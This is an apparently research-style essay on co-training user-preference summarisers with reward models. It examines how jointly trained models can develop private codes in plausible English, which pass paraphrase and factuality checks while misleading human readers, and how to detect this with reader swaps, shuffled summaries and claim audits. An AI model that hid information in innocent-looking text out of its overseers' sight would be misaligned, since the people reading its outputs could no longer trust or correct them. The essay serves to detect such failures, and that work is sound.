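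Sorting claims this way does not separate the first row from the third. "Prefers long answers" is true of Ana, and reversing it would change the reward model's predictions, just as reversing "prefers cats" would. Lazaridou and colleagues found such a case when they limited the speaker to captions that people had written for the picture. In one test the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, and the trained listener still picked the right one. They suggest that the speaker and listener had settled on some extra meaning, perhaps the hat's colour or the brightness of the image.

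Such a claim passes any check against the user's record, but it would mislead Ana if she edited her summary. If she deleted "prefers long answers" because she wanted shorter ones, the reward model would still score long and short responses as before, but it would stop favouring responses about cats.

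## Recognising codes shared by jointly trained models

Nobody appears to have demonstrated a private code shared by a user summariser and its reward model, but hardly anyone has looked for one. PLUS summaries helped GPT-4o, so they contain some information in ordinary language, but they could also contain a code. The summaries from Chen and colleagues' alternating training worked far better with the fine-tuned chatbot than with the original one. This could be because the summaries contained a code or because they were extremely long.

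Other pairs of jointly trained models provide better evidence. In each pair, one model produces a message, the other makes a prediction from it, and both learn from how good the prediction is.

### Passing an internal state through English

While a language model processes text, it represents each token at each layer as a long list of numbers, called an activation. At the AI company Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models to turn activations into English and back. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Both models train to reduce

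loss = average of ‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

where h is the activation, z is the description, and ĥ(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, and the reconstructor by supervised training on the same descriptions.

The verbaliser and reconstructor would be nearly the same as PLUS if a user context replaced the activation and a reward model replaced the reconstructor. Both systems use a KL penalty, and neither loss depends on what the words mean, so relabelling the words leaves both losses unchanged. But the reconstructor has to recover a long list of numbers, whereas a reward model only has to predict a choice between two responses. The verbaliser can also write several times as much as a PLUS summariser.

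Another difference is that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned both models before joint training, rather than starting from ordinary chat models. They used summaries, written by Claude, of the text leading up to each activation. In some early runs without this step, the verbaliser's output became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving, so joint training can raise the score with unreadable text. The risk is probably lower for a user summariser, because it can already read its input. Without the extra step, a verbaliser has never received an activation in place of a word, and it begins by writing nonsense.

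#### Rewriting the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden encoding in the final system by rewriting the descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. If the information depended on particular words, their order or the punctuation, a rewrite that kept the meaning should destroy that information. They measured the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average activation and 1 if its reconstruction is perfect. The trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

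Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French each caused only a small drop, which did not grow during training. Removing contradictory claims to make the text coherent, or cutting it to two or three sentences, caused much larger drops. These rewrites also remove content, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't count the larger drops as clear signs of a code. That is reasonable, although a reader that benefits from contradictions is not using the text quite as a person would. They conclude there is little evidence of hidden encoding, but think enough further training would probably produce it.

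They also edited some descriptions, as Ana might edit her summary. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyming couplet, and the description of its activation mentioned "rabbit" as the likely rhyme. They replaced the references to rabbits with references to mice, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The edit worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes. The reconstructor must therefore have used "rabbit" and "mouse" in close to their ordinary sense, at least in this example.

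#### Invented details

The descriptions were often wrong about specifics. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about a text's general theme were correct more often than names or quotations. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

These invented details aren't necessarily a code. Any reader can still infer from the name of the wrong Korean chronicle that the topic is Korean history. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction most, deleting false but related ones harmed it less, and deleting unrelated ones harmed it least. The pattern was noisy, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim.

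Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this ordering is expected if the score rewards closeness to the activation rather than truth. In their view, a description can identify a state without explaining it. They imagine a description that makes two claims, that an activation occurs around words like "sorry" and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. If the first claim is enough to rebuild the activation, the second can be false without lowering the score.

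The same could happen with the reason in "prefers detailed answers because she is an engineer", if the reward model needs only the preference. Šekrst and Geld accept that an explanatory phrase sometimes affects the reconstruction. Their argument is conceptual and doesn't establish how often such phrases are false, but it is a good reason to trust a summary's explanations less than the preferences they are meant to explain.

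### Codes in a synthetic test

Dingeto looked for private codes in a setting where every fact is known. He trained small language models on stories built from a template with five blanks: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. He then trained a verbaliser and a reconstructor on activations taken after the first three facts appeared but before the last two. He built both on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, the size of the smallest PLUS reward model.

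Dingeto looked for false claims that the reconstruction depended on by swapping each claim for another of the same type, such as one place for another, and measuring how far the reconstruction score fell. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the description in the table scored 0.94.

| Claim in the description | Fact in the story | Fall in score when the claim changes |
|---|---|---|
| Name: Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
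| Place: market | Forest | 0.10 |
| Object: mirror | Compass | 0.11 |
| Activity: paint | Juggle | 0.14 |
| Ending: shell | Bead | 0.00 |

Three false claims mattered, while the one true claim hardly did. The word "paint" mattered most, although the activation came from a point in the story before any activity had appeared. The word must have been conveying something else about the activation.

Codes like this appeared in all five standard training runs, three on stories and two on descriptions of marketplace purchases. For the coded blanks, the share of claims that the reconstruction depended on was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share that were true.

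Dingeto then swapped in a reconstructor that had never been trained on the pair's descriptions. The share of claims in the coded blanks that affected the reconstruction fell from 53 to 89% with the original reconstructor to 8 to 23% with the independent one. True claims kept their effect, which they should have lost if the new reconstructor were simply worse. The result was almost the same when the independent reconstructor had learned from descriptions with different phrasing and word order. These results are strong evidence that the conventions were private to the pair.

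The setting is artificial, with a small vocabulary and a fixed sentence template. The template may have encouraged codes, because the verbaliser had to name an activity and an ending even when the activation contained neither, so those words could take on another use. A PLUS summariser can leave a topic out, but its PRISM prompt mentions verbosity, diversity and fluency, so it may comment on them even when the user's record has little to do with them.

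Missing information does not fully explain the codes. In the marketplace runs, a simple classifier could recover some facts from the activation 55 to 72% of the time, but the verbaliser stated them correctly only 15 to 26% of the time. When Dingeto trained the underlying language model to keep chosen facts easy to recover, new verbalisers stated those facts correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared in five runs. Developers can't retrain a user's record in this way, but the result suggests that codes are less likely when the evidence for a preference is clear, as in Pets, than when it is faint, as it often is in PRISM.

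### How both results can hold

The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Dingeto also tested a publicly released verbaliser and reconstructor for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open language model, and found that the pair mostly passed the kind of rewriting test that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used.

| Change to the description | Reconstruction score | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 100% |
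| Paraphrase | 0.75 | 89% |
| Hide function words, such as "the" | 0.72 | 85% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 | 83% |
| Shuffle all the words | 0.32 | 37% |
| Hide content words | 0.04 | 4% |

The released reconstructor depends on the description's meaning, not its exact wording. Yet when Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time, only about 2% of the changes clearly affected the score. This is a lower bound because the method missed most cases in a control where the activation was known to encode the topic. The released pair's descriptions seem to convey a text's general subject, with most of their specific claims, true or false, making little difference to the score. Dingeto found private codes only in the synthetic runs, so his results don't contradict the finding for Anthropic's much larger models.

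The two tests also detect different codes. Paraphrasing exposes a code that depends on exact wording but may miss one that depends on meaning, because a paraphrase or French translation of "carrying a mirror" still mentions a mirror. Similarly, if a reward model has learned that "prefers short answers" indicates a cat lover, "likes brief replies" will probably have the same effect. An independent reader can expose both kinds of code because it never learned the convention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' rewriting tests all used the co-trained reconstructor, so they do not rule out a code based on meaning.

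Dingeto's results for Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text, fall in between. Changing a word in the verbaliser's descriptions affected the reconstruction 48% of the time at the most sensitive threshold, but only 6% of the words were true. The same combination of false claims and dependence on them therefore also occurs outside the synthetic stories. However, Dingeto measured the dependence with the co-trained reconstructor, so another reader might have used the false words in the same way.

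### Codes made only of true statements

Older research shows that two models can develop a code even when the first can't add words of its own. In selective rationalisation, a selector picks a few words from a text, and a predictor predicts a label from those words alone. The selected words are supposed to explain the prediction.

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, describe a way this can fail, which they call degeneration. A selector that can already tell whether a review is positive or negative could pick the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one. The predictor would then be right every time, even though the chosen words explain nothing.

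One experiment on this problem used 10% of the words in beer reviews to predict whether the reviewer liked the beer's appearance. A predictor given the full text was right 87.6% of the time. The last column of the table gives the share of selected words that came from passages people had marked as relevant.

| Selector | Prediction accuracy | Relevant words |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the review | 82.1% | 86.1% |
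| Also receives a predicted label | 87.1% | 68.4% |
| Also trains against a third model | 86.2% | 85.7% |

Giving the selector a predicted label improved accuracy but made the selected words much less relevant. In one very negative review, the selector picked "no" twice and a full stop followed by "looks", but left out "pretty gross". The third model tries to predict the label from the words the selector leaves out, and the selector loses reward when those words are too informative. This restored most of the relevance but lowered accuracy by about one point.

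On Pets, the PLUS summariser resembles the selector that has access to the label, because it has a single fact to convey and can infer it from past choices. Yu and colleagues also got more relevant words (90.1%) when the predictor had to estimate the original numerical rating, which gives the selector more detailed feedback. A preference pair provides only a binary label, so in this respect PLUS may be more prone to codes than the autoencoder, which has to match a whole activation.

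In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) give a more extreme example from image recognition. They tested an existing method, L2X, on handwritten digits. Its selector showed the predictor a single pixel from each image, and the predictor identified the digit with 96.0% accuracy. One pixel can't normally distinguish ten digits, but the selector had recognised the digit itself and encoded it in its choice of pixel.

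Jethani and colleagues checked this with an independent predictor trained on images with random pixels hidden. The predictor was right 11.4% of the time when given the pixels that L2X had selected, close to the 10% expected from guessing. For two other jointly trained methods, accuracy fell from about 93% with their own predictors to between 50 and 57% with the independent one. When they instead trained the selector against a predictor that learned only from random selections, accuracy was 93.8% with that predictor and 86.7% with the independent one.

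They warn that a new predictor trained on the selector's output is not an independent check, because it can learn the code too. Similarly, if a new reward model trained on a co-trained summariser's user summaries predicts well, the summaries contain usable information, but that information may not be in plain English.

A selector can also reveal the value of a feature it leaves out. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If troponin is high, a heart scan may be the best guide to a patient's risk, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be better. A selector that shows the scan only when troponin is high therefore reveals the troponin result without showing it. In synthetic tests of this kind, three jointly trained methods selected the feature that, like troponin, determined which other feature was useful in only 24 to 62% of cases, though it mattered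 in every case.

A user summary could contain a hidden code. If the summariser mentions tone only for people who dislike jargon, the reward model can learn to penalise jargon whenever a summary mentions tone. Every statement in the summary might be true, but a user reading it would not see that their dislike of jargon affected the scores.

Wang and Lee (2018), in *Learning to Encode Text as Human-Readable Summaries*, worked with free text, which is closer to PLUS. They trained one model to summarise documents and another to reconstruct the documents from the summaries. They also added a third model that pushed the summaries to resemble human-written sentences, which helps readability but does not ensure that the summaries are true.

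### Warning signs

The most informative sign of a shared code is a rise in accuracy that only the co-trained reader shows. Suppose a reward model improves from 62% to 68% late in training, while a chatbot outside the training stays at 60% with the same summaries and preference pairs. The extra six points might come from a code, or from the reward model learning what most people like. In the second case, the reward model should do about as well with summaries from an earlier stage of training.

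Some gap between the two readers is normal, because a reader usually gets better at a task when trained on it. A gap that widens as the summariser trains is more worrying, especially if the outside reader still responds sensibly to true claims, as Dingeto's independent reconstructor did.

A code is easier to notice if it uses stray punctuation, garbled text, or an unusual expression that recurs for users with little in common. But strange writing doesn't prove that there is a code. The writing quality of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' descriptions declined steadily during training, yet paraphrasing them did little harm. A code can also use ordinary phrases, such as "carrying a mirror", so comparing phrases with the users' records is more useful. If "prefers short answers" becomes common in summaries of users whose past choices show no such preference, the reward model may be using it for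 something else.

A third sign is that small rewordings change predictions. If replacing "brief" with "short" lowers the predicted probability of Ben's choice from 73% to 55%, the reward model is responding to more than the meaning. Small models can be sensitive to wording even without a code, so a reward model trained on summaries from the reference summariser is a useful baseline.

The rewordings also need checking. One language model that Dingeto tried for editing claims made valid edits only 68.4% of the time. Most of the invalid edits also changed surrounding text, and they made the reconstruction appear about seven times as dependent on the claims as it was.

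A code based on meaning can survive rewording, so it also helps to test whether a statement affects unrelated choices. For example, one could change "prefers short answers" to "prefers long answers" and have the reward model score two equally long responses, one about cats and one about dogs. If the change alters which response the model favours, the model is not using the phrase in its ordinary sense.

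## Detecting generic profiles

A generic profile can be faithful and still not help predict which of two responses a user will choose. For example, "is curious and likes clear information" is true of Ana, but also of almost anyone else who uses a chatbot.

Co-training can produce generic profiles because each model's training signal depends on how the other model writes or uses the summary. If the summariser writes uninformative summaries and the reward model ignores them, neither model gets a training signal to change.

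### How the loop can stall

If the reward model ignores the summary, r(A | z) equals r(A) for every z, and all summaries of Ana earn the same reward on a given preference pair. Rewards still differ between pairs because some choices are easier to predict, but those differences don't depend on what the summariser wrote. If GRPO compared several summaries of Ana on the same pair, it would give them all an advantage of zero. PPO, as PLUS uses it, divides the advantages by the batch's standard deviation, which turns the differences between pairs into full-sized updates in random directions.

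If the summaries contain nothing specific, users whose summaries share a phrase split over a choice in the same proportions as everyone else. The reward model can't lower its loss by relying on the phrase, so it learns to ignore the phrase.

When both conditions hold, neither model can improve on its own, and the pair has the same predictions and loss as a single shared reward model.

A small example shows what it takes to leave this point. Suppose half the users prefer long responses and half prefer short ones, and each summary contains either "prefers detail" or "prefers brevity". If a share q of the summaries name the right preference, the optimal reward model scores the response that fits the summary higher than the other by d = ln(q / (1 − q)). The reward for a right summary is then exactly d higher than for a wrong one, because ln σ(d) − ln σ(−d) = d.

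| Summaries that name the right preference | Reward model's best lead, and extra reward for a right summary |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 51% | 0.04 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 75% | 1.10 |

At 50%, right summaries get no extra reward, so training doesn't favour them. Just above 50%, they get slightly more reward, so the summariser writes more of them, the reward model relies on them more, and the extra reward grows. In theory any small signal is enough to start this process, but an extra reward of 0.04 is easily lost among differences between pairs that can be ten times as large. PLUS also has at most 156 rounds in one pass through its data.

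The KL penalty is too weak to keep PLUS at the resting point. If the reference summariser is right 50% of the time, moving to 55% lowers the best possible loss by about 0.005 and adds about 0.005 to the KL divergence. With β at 0.01, the added penalty is only about a hundredth of the gain, and β would have to be above 1 to cancel the gain.

Escape therefore depends mostly on what the first summaries contain. Nam and colleagues found that their untrained summariser often gave Pets users descriptions that would fit a lover of either animal. It described one user, for example, as interested in pets "that can vary in behavior or communication". But most of the untrained summaries must have been more useful than this, since a reward model trained on them reached 96% accuracy.

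The first signal was much weaker on P2, where untrained summaries improved on the shared model by less than two points, yet the co-trained pair went on to gain eleven. In Wang and colleagues' rerun, PLUS finished within two points of the shared model. That is consistent with a stalled training loop, but accuracy alone can't confirm it. Warm-starting the reward model would help only if the first summaries contained information it could learn from.

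### Posterior collapse, the same failure with vectors

VPL settles into the same state when its reward model learns to ignore the user vectors. Kim and Kim suggest two causes. Noisy, varied choices are hard for the encoder to compress into a vector, so its early output is unstable and the reward model learns to predict choices without it. The reward model also receives the full prompt and response, which are enough to predict many choices without the vector. Both causes could also apply to summaries.

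A further problem with VPL is that its loss includes a KL penalty for moving each user's vector away from a standard distribution shared by all users, so the penalty is smallest when the vector contains no information about the user. The penalty in PLUS instead measures distance from the reference summariser, which writes from the user's record. Returning to the reference summariser would therefore not erase the user-specific details its summaries already contained.

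To test for collapse, Kim and Kim reversed every choice in a user's record to create an imaginary user with the opposite tastes, then compared the two users' vectors. On Pets, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model produced vectors with opposite signs. An 8-billion-parameter one produced nearly identical vectors, so collapse can occur even on the simplest dataset, and a larger model doesn't necessarily prevent it. The test also works for text summaries. If Ana's record is reversed, her summary isn't describing her choices unless it changes from "prefers detailed answers" to something like "prefers short answers".

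*Variational Meta Reinforcement Learning for Social Robotics* (2022) gives another way to spot collapse in vectors, by checking the KL divergence separately for each number in the vector. It also lists known causes of collapse, including an encoder that lags behind the model it serves. This could matter for PLUS, where the summariser's learning rate is an eighteenth of the reward model's.

*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) uses the term "posterior collapse" for a different fault, in which VPL's encoder produced invalid numbers in two simulated control tasks. Developers would notice invalid numbers quickly, but a reward model whose scores don't depend on the user can train without any visible error.

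### Summaries that state majority tastes

A summary can affect the reward model's scores and still contain little information about the user. Suppose 80 users in 100 prefer detailed answers, and the summariser writes "prefers detailed answers" about all of them. Early in training, the phrase might lead the reward model to predict an 80% chance of the detailed response instead of 50%, which lowers the average loss from 0.693 to 0.500. Later the reward model learns to predict 80% without the phrase, and the phrase no longer lowers the loss. But the reward doesn't penalise the phrase, so training doesn't push the summariser to drop it.

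When there is little evidence about a user, guessing the majority taste is also safe. In *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a summariser at LinkedIn to help predict which jobs people would apply for. Given only a school leader's current role and education, it added that the person's skills included public speaking and Microsoft Office. They present this as a useful way to fill in sparse profiles, but the added skills describe school leaders in general, and the summary reports them as if they had been observed in this person.

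A model that reads the summaries but isn't trained with the summariser can benefit from descriptions of majority tastes for longer than the reward model can, because it never learns those tastes from the labels. This may explain part of the improvement that PLUS summaries gave GPT-4o on PRISM. The table compares GPT-4o's accuracy, in per cent, with that of the stronger GPT-4.1 without a summary.

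| Conversations | GPT-4o, no summary | GPT-4o, with summary | GPT-4.1, no summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| About values | 65.7 | 77.3 | 75.5 |
| Controversial topics | 52.2 | 73.0 | 69.1 |
| New users | 65.9 | 72.1 | 74.4 |

GPT-4.1 does about as well with no information about the user as GPT-4o does with a summary. Much of the information GPT-4o got from the summaries could therefore be about what PRISM participants like in general, which makes its improvement weaker evidence that the summaries describe individuals.

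#### The published PRISM summaries

Nam and colleagues print five PRISM summaries as full sentences. All five mention detail, three describe a preference for balance and two a preference for facts. One user wants a balance "between detail and brevity", which would fit almost anyone. Shorter excerpts are more varied and include a preference for "practical suggestions over lengthy explanations".

The sample exaggerates the similarity somewhat, because Nam and colleagues chose three of the five summaries to illustrate users who value diversity and detail. But the choices in these examples can also be predicted with little knowledge of the user. One user asked whether a relationship between a 21-year-old man and a 52-year-old woman could be genuine. The rejected response suggested that anyone who found it odd was probably too immature for a relationship. Most people would probably have rejected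 that response, and any of the three summaries would have supported choosing the other one.

The prompt's hint about verbosity, diversity and fluency probably contributes, since the summaries repeatedly mention length and diverse perspectives. But it can't be the whole explanation, because none of the five summaries mentions fluency, and factual answers come up even though the prompt doesn't hint at them. The instruction to ignore topics also removes much of what distinguishes one person's conversations from another's. A developer could separate these influences by removing the hint, retraining, and comparing the results with the reference summariser's text about the same people.

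The P2 results are more reassuring because the two types of user disagree on every pair, so a single description of everyone could not have produced an eleven-point lead over a well-trained shared model. On PRISM, the summaries may well be largely generic, since the lead was small for known users and negative for new ones.

### Summaries that keep only the decisive features

A summary can be right about a person's main preference and omit everything else. Arora and colleagues observed something like this when they compared rewards. Their frozen reader predicts from a summary whether a member will apply for a job. One reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The other, for a member who did apply, is

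reward = log p(yes) − log p(no)

with the sign reversed for a member who didn't, and with limits at −4 and 6.

Under this log-probability reward, the summaries concentrated on members' recent activity and included little from their profiles or other sources. Arora and colleagues call this a "selection effect". They think the summariser favours features that make the reader much more confident and drops those that change its confidence only slightly. In their example of an invented system administrator, the 1-or-0 reward produced a summary that lists skills such as Linux, Azure and network security. The log-probability reward produced one that mostly repeats the kinds of job the member had applied for and ends with the claim that such jobs are extremely relevant.

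Their measurements support only part of this account. A language model judged the summaries from the log-probability reward to be less accurate (84.7% versus 89.5%) and much more repetitive. But coverage, the share of input sources reflected in the summary, was almost the same, at 80.1% and 80.7%. A source may count as covered after a single mention, so the measure could miss a shift in emphasis. Still, the evidence for the selection effect comes mainly from reading examples.

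PLUS also uses a log-probability reward, but it differs from Arora and colleagues'. Suppose the evidence justifies only 60% confidence in a prediction. Under Arora and colleagues' reward, a reader with 60% confidence earns 0.08 on average, while one confident enough to reach the upper limit when it is right earns 2.0. Under the PLUS reward, 60% confidence earns the highest average. Increasing a correct prediction's lead from 2 to 4 adds 2 to Arora and colleagues' reward but only 0.11 to the PLUS reward. PLUS therefore gives much less incentive to pile up evidence for one conclusion.

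A word limit could still produce a milder version of the problem. Suppose Ana's dislike of jargon matters in one pair out of 20, and mentioning it would raise the probability of her choice there from 50% to 88%. That adds 0.028 to the average reward. A clearer statement of her liking for detail might raise the probability from 88% to 92% on every pair, which adds 0.044. If the summary has room for only one, training favours the clearer statement, and the summary leaves out her dislike of jargon. *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* acknowledges that its method, BLUE, may similarly leave out subtle traits that add little to its reward.

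### Profiles that became more specific

BLUE also provides the best published evidence that training can make profiles less generic. Its case study follows two users' profiles through training. One user had bought mostly cycling equipment. This user's first profile focused on comfort, durability and safety, and included speculation about a reflective vest or a new pump. After 400 training steps, the profile focused on cycling gear, safety accessories and portable camping items.

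The profiles improved, but unevenly. The first profile already mentioned cycling, and the later one added an interest in "portable hydration solutions" that nothing in the purchase history supports. The second user had visited about 40 places in New York State, including two fishing-tackle shops, but no version of the profile mentions fishing. After 800 steps, the profile still ends with a wish for "a welcoming, comfortable experience".

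BLUE also discourages generic profiles in two ways that PLUS does not. Its embedding model is frozen while the profile writer trains, so it can't learn to ignore the profiles. Part of the reward also measures how well the item a user chose next matches that user's profile compared with the other profiles in the batch. If all 64 users in a batch had the same profile, this part would equal ln(1/64), or −4.16, whatever the profile contained. When the comparison between users was removed, the right book ranked in the top ten of 100 candidates in 46.4% of cases, down from 51.6%. For clothing, the share fell from 30.6% to 28.6%.

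BLUE's results are encouraging for training on prediction in general, but they don't show that the PLUS reward would have the same effect, because PLUS compares two responses for one user and never compares users with each other.

### Comparing summaries between users

The quickest check is to measure how similar different users' summaries are. An embedding model that wasn't used in training can turn each summary into a vector, and the average similarity between users shows whether the summaries are converging. This average needs a baseline, because nearly every summary begins with something like "The user prefers". Two useful baselines are the similarity between the reference summariser's summaries of different users and the similarity between two summaries of the same user, written from separate halves of the record.

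High similarity between summaries can be correct, as in Pets, where half the users should get much the same summary. Low similarity can also mislead, since a summariser can word the same generic claim in many ways or invent a different detail for each person.

The summariser's own probabilities avoid some of these problems. For each summary z, a developer can calculate

log p(z | own record) − log [average p(z | record) over all users]

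The average result estimates the mutual information between users and summaries. If it is close to zero, the summariser would have written the same things about anyone. However, the estimate counts all information about the user, including details that are irrelevant to any choice.

In a matching test, a person or an outside model reads a summary and picks its user from several candidates. The candidates' records should come from conversations that the summariser did not receive. Otherwise, the reader could identify Ana just from a passing mention of heat pumps that appears in both her summary and her record. With ten candidates, random guessing picks the right user 10% of the time. The best possible score depends on how much the users differ. If five of ten Pets users like cats and a summary conveys only that, even a perfect reader will pick the right user 20% of the time.

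### The shuffled-summary test

The shuffled-summary test shows whether the reward model uses what is specific to the user, which neither comparison does. It keeps the preference pairs and the reward model the same, but gives the model another user's summary and measures how far accuracy falls. The figures in this table are invented.

| Own summary | Another user's | No summary | Likely explanation |
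|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 61% | 60% | Most of the gain is specific to the user |
| 68% | 67% | 60% | The summaries mostly state majority tastes |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | The summaries don't help the reader |
| 68% | 52% | 60% | The gain is specific, and wrong summaries mislead |

In the first row, the user's own summary adds 8 points. Another user's summary adds 1 point, so 7 of the 8 points are specific to the user. The remaining point could come from statements about what most people like, or from swaps between users with similar tastes.

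The last row shows why all three figures are necessary. On P2, a random swap gives the reward model a summary of a user of the same type about half the time. If the model is right 69% of the time with a summary of the right type and 31% with the wrong one, its shuffled accuracy will be 50%. This 19-point fall would be much larger than the 11 points PLUS gained over the shared model, because it includes the harm done by misleading summaries.

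A reward model trained only with summaries may do badly when tested without one simply because the input is unfamiliar, which would make the summaries look more useful than they are. A shared model trained separately without summaries is a fairer baseline. *Personalized RewardBench* attributes part of the accuracy that models achieve without user information to the overlap between personal and universal preferences, and a shared model captures that overlap.

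Summaries written in a private code would pass this test. If the reward model has learned to treat "prefers short answers" as a sign of a cat lover, using that summary for a dog lover will lower accuracy just as "prefers cats" would.

As with the win rates, Nam and colleagues report no shuffled results for the reward model. The test requires no retraining, so anyone with the trained models and the PRISM data could run it. Running it with GPT-4o as the reader would also show how much of that model's gain depends on having the right person's summary.

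The developer should repeat the shuffle several times and average the results, since one set of swaps may pair similar users by chance. On PRISM's roughly 1,000 test pairs, a 7-point fall in accuracy would be clear, but a 2-point fall could easily be chance. Recording the average loss also helps, because a summary that raises the probability of Ana's choice from 60% to 75% leaves accuracy unchanged but lowers the loss for that pair by 0.22.

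## Testing whether a summary means what it says

Summaries written in a private code can pass the shuffled-summary test. To check whether the words have their usual meaning, a developer has to compare the summary with the user's record, give it to other readers, change its wording, and ask the user about it.

These tests have no standard pass marks. The reference summariser is usually the best baseline, because co-training can't have caused a fault that was already there. Testing held-out users at several points in training is also useful, because the effect of a code between the two models should grow as they adapt to each other.

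### Checking each claim against the record

The first test needs only the summaries and the user contexts. The developer splits each summary into single claims. For example, "an engineer who prefers detailed answers with figures" becomes one claim about Ana's job, one about detail and one about figures. An auditor, who may be a person or a model that had no part in the training, then decides whether the user's context supports each claim, contradicts it or doesn't bear on it, and quotes the evidence.

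In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment*, Li, Zhong and Kamalloo (2026) audited profiles of users of the social network Bluesky this way. They split 50 profiles into 1,288 claims and had Claude Opus 4.8 look for at least one post that supported each claim. It found support for 88.2% of them, and a smaller human audit found support for 87.5%. To catch invented evidence, they also searched the cited posts for the quoted text and found it in 93.4% of cases.

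These checks are reassuring but limited. A quotation may be real and still not support the claim. The human and the model could also count similar numbers of unsupported claims while disagreeing about which ones they are.

The profiles came from prompting a language model, without reinforcement learning, so 88.2% is a rough baseline for an untrained summariser and doesn't measure the effect of co-training. The profiles still contain about three unsupported claims each. If shorter summaries made four claims each with the same error rate, and the errors were independent, the record would fully support only 61% of them.

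#### Why preferences are harder to check than facts

A preference is a pattern across choices, so it takes more evidence to establish than a fact such as owning a catering business, which a user can state in one post. On PRISM, the PLUS summariser receives three past choices per user. A user who doesn't care about length will still pick the longer response at least twice about half the time, and the shorter one at least twice the rest of the time. An auditor who accepted two choices out of three as support would therefore find a length preference in every record.

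A stricter check uses choices the summariser never received. If Ana's summary says she prefers detail, she should also choose the more detailed response in most of her other conversations. In a comparable test, Li and colleagues gave a language model a profile and a held-out post and asked whether the profiled user had written the post. The model was right in 82.8% of 1,000 cases. This tests the profile as a whole, so a developer would still need to check individual claims to find the wrong ones.

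Some claims can't be clearly judged as supported or unsupported. In one example from Wu and colleagues, the record contains only book titles and ratings, but the trained summary includes an interest in books that are "well-written and engaging", which nothing in the record could confirm or refute. One of the PLUS summaries from Nam and colleagues contains the sentence "The assistant prefers clear explanations", which is literally a claim about the chatbot. An auditor who quietly corrects it to "the user" will miss the error, and the reward model may or may not make the same correction. Claims like these belong in a separate category, because counting them as supported would hide a summariser's drift towards statements that nobody can check.

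#### Comparing summaries for factuality

To measure factuality, Wu and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the user's history and two summaries in random order, and asked which one kept better to facts that the history supports. The table gives the share of comparisons, excluding ties, that the RLPF summary won. RLAIF, a rival method, trains the summariser on a language model's ratings of its summaries, including their accuracy.

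| Dataset | Against the untrained summariser | Against RLAIF |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 2015 | 61.3% | 62.5% |
| Amazon Books | 72.9% | 40.1% |
| Google Local Review | 77.6% | 50.0% |

Training on prediction alone made the summaries look more factual on all three datasets, even though the reward contained no check on facts. Wu and colleagues argue that a summary has to be factually consistent to support accurate predictions. This fits what they saw in the summaries. The untrained summariser sometimes named popular films, such as *The Godfather*, that weren't in the user's history, and training made this less common but didn't eliminate it.

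A win rate doesn't give the number of false claims, so the winning summary could contain three and the losing one four. Shorter summaries also have an advantage, because they contain fewer claims that could be wrong. The RLPF summaries were shorter than the untrained ones on every dataset, and the highest win rate came on Google Local Review, where training cut the average length from 260 tokens to 133.

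The rater may also have been judging general quality rather than factuality. It judged factuality, conciseness and readability in a single answer, and on each dataset the three win rates against the untrained summariser were within about seven points of each other. On MovieLens it declared a tie on factuality only once in 7,520 comparisons, although ties were allowed. Counting supported claims would avoid most of these problems.

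A trained summariser passes if the record supports at least as large a share of its claims as of the reference summariser's, and if no unsupported claim recurs among users who make similar choices. Recurring unsupported claims matter because they are the most likely to have taken on another meaning. For example, if "prefers short answers" lacks support mainly in the summaries of cat lovers, the reward model has probably had a chance to learn to associate the phrase with loving cats.

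Even a perfect score doesn't show how the reward model uses the claims or whether they describe real preferences. Li and colleagues found that models sometimes mistook incidental features of a record for tastes. For example, someone who had watched several films from a narrow range of years might get recommendations only from those years. The claim "Watches films from the late 1990s" would pass the audit even if the person had never paid attention to release dates.

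### Giving the summaries to another reader

In a reader swap, the developer gives the same summaries and preference pairs to a reader that has never trained on them. A plain statement should still help this reader, but any convention shared only by the summariser and its original reward model should not.

The result is easiest to interpret as the share of the training gain that carries over:

share carried over = outside reader's gain ÷ training reader's gain

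Each gain is the reader's accuracy with the trained summaries minus its accuracy with the untrained ones. Comparing gains accounts for some readers being better at the task than others.

Wu and colleagues trained a summariser against Gemini 1.0 Pro, then gave its summaries to another Google model, PaLM-2 S. On MovieLens, they reported that Gemini's accuracy at predicting the next film rose from 0.607 to 0.719, a gain of 0.112. PaLM-2 S rose from 0.578 to 0.674, a gain of 0.096, so by this calculation 86% of the gain carried over.

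| Task | Gain for the training reader | Gain for the second reader | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next film, MovieLens | 0.112 | 0.096 | 86% |
| Next book, Amazon | 0.045 | 0.045 | 100% |
| Favourite genre, MovieLens | 0.044 | 0.018 | 41% |
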